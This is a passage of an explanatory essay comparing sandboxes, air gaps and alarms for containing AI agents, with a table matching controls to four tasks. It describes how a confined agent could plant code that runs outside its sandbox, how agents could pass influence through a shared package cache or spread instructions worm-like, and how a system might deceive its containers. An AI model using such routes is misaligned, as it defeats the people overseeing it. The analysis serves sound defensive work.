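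Even a confined agent can do harm through work that people accept from it. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that a confined agent could plant code that runs later, outside the sandbox, when the user saves a file. OpenAI therefore relies on training as well as the sandbox. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, similarly points out that a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a booking system, but not whose booking it may change.

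In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes how agents in separate sandboxes influenced one another through a shared package cache. He argues that personal AI assistants could spread harmful instructions to one another through email and shared documents, like a computer worm. An air gap isn't a practical defense, because an assistant that can't read email is of little use to most owners.

The two sides partly disagree about how much time and work isolation takes. Software isolation can add little delay. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a healthcare system, measured an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. File reads were 20–40% slower, but this hardly affected response times. A physical gap takes much more staff time and causes much more delay, and AI developers have published no figures for it. In the Harvard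 Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens says that society hasn't agreed on how much development speed to give up for safety.

How practical isolation is depends on the task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a US government programme that ran researchers' software in virtual machines with no network access. This suited the programme because the test data was already inside the machines. A hacking test can often work the same way if staff load the practice programs and packages beforehand. A programming assistant is harder to isolate. OpenAI blocks Codex's network access by default, which prevents it from uploading stolen data but also from downloading components it needs.

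The deepest disagreement is about how capable the contained system is. Ptacek has in mind a fairly ordinary hacker in a weak sandbox, whom a physical gap would stop. Gruetzemacher is also concerned with systems that might deceive or persuade the people containing them, and a gap doesn't stop a system from talking to those people. Mickens and colleagues take a position between the two. They propose isolation as a supplement to work on a model's aims, because that work can't yet guarantee good behaviour.

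For today's hacking tests, the practitioners' argument for an air gap is stronger, because the developers have switched off other safeguards, outsiders would suffer any harm, and the tests rarely need a live connection. But an air gap does not replace work on the model's aims if the developer plans to connect the model afterwards.

### What each task can bear

The table gives a reasonable combination of isolation and alarms for each of four common tasks, based on what the task needs from outside the system and how much disruption a false alarm would cause. It isn't an industry standard.

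| Task | Isolation it can bear | Alarms it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cyber abilities | A physically separate network, with packages and practice targets loaded beforehand, and agents kept apart from each other | An automatic stop after any contact outside the assigned target, plus decoys and action review; a classifier for hacking would go off constantly |
| Training with tools | No route to the internet, with stored copies of packages and web pages; a physical gap if no task needs live data | An automatic pause after any outgoing attempt, plus chain-of-thought monitoring whose results don't feed back into training |
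| Storing weights | Encrypted offline copies for backup, and a strict hardware cap on egress for copies in use | An automatic block on unusually large transfers, decoy credentials, and an alert whenever someone opens a stored copy |
| Public service | No air gap; virtual machines, limited outgoing connections, and eventually hardware that can run the weights but not release them | Cheap probes on every request, a slower classifier for doubtful ones, and action review for agents; staff get a page only for the most serious cases |
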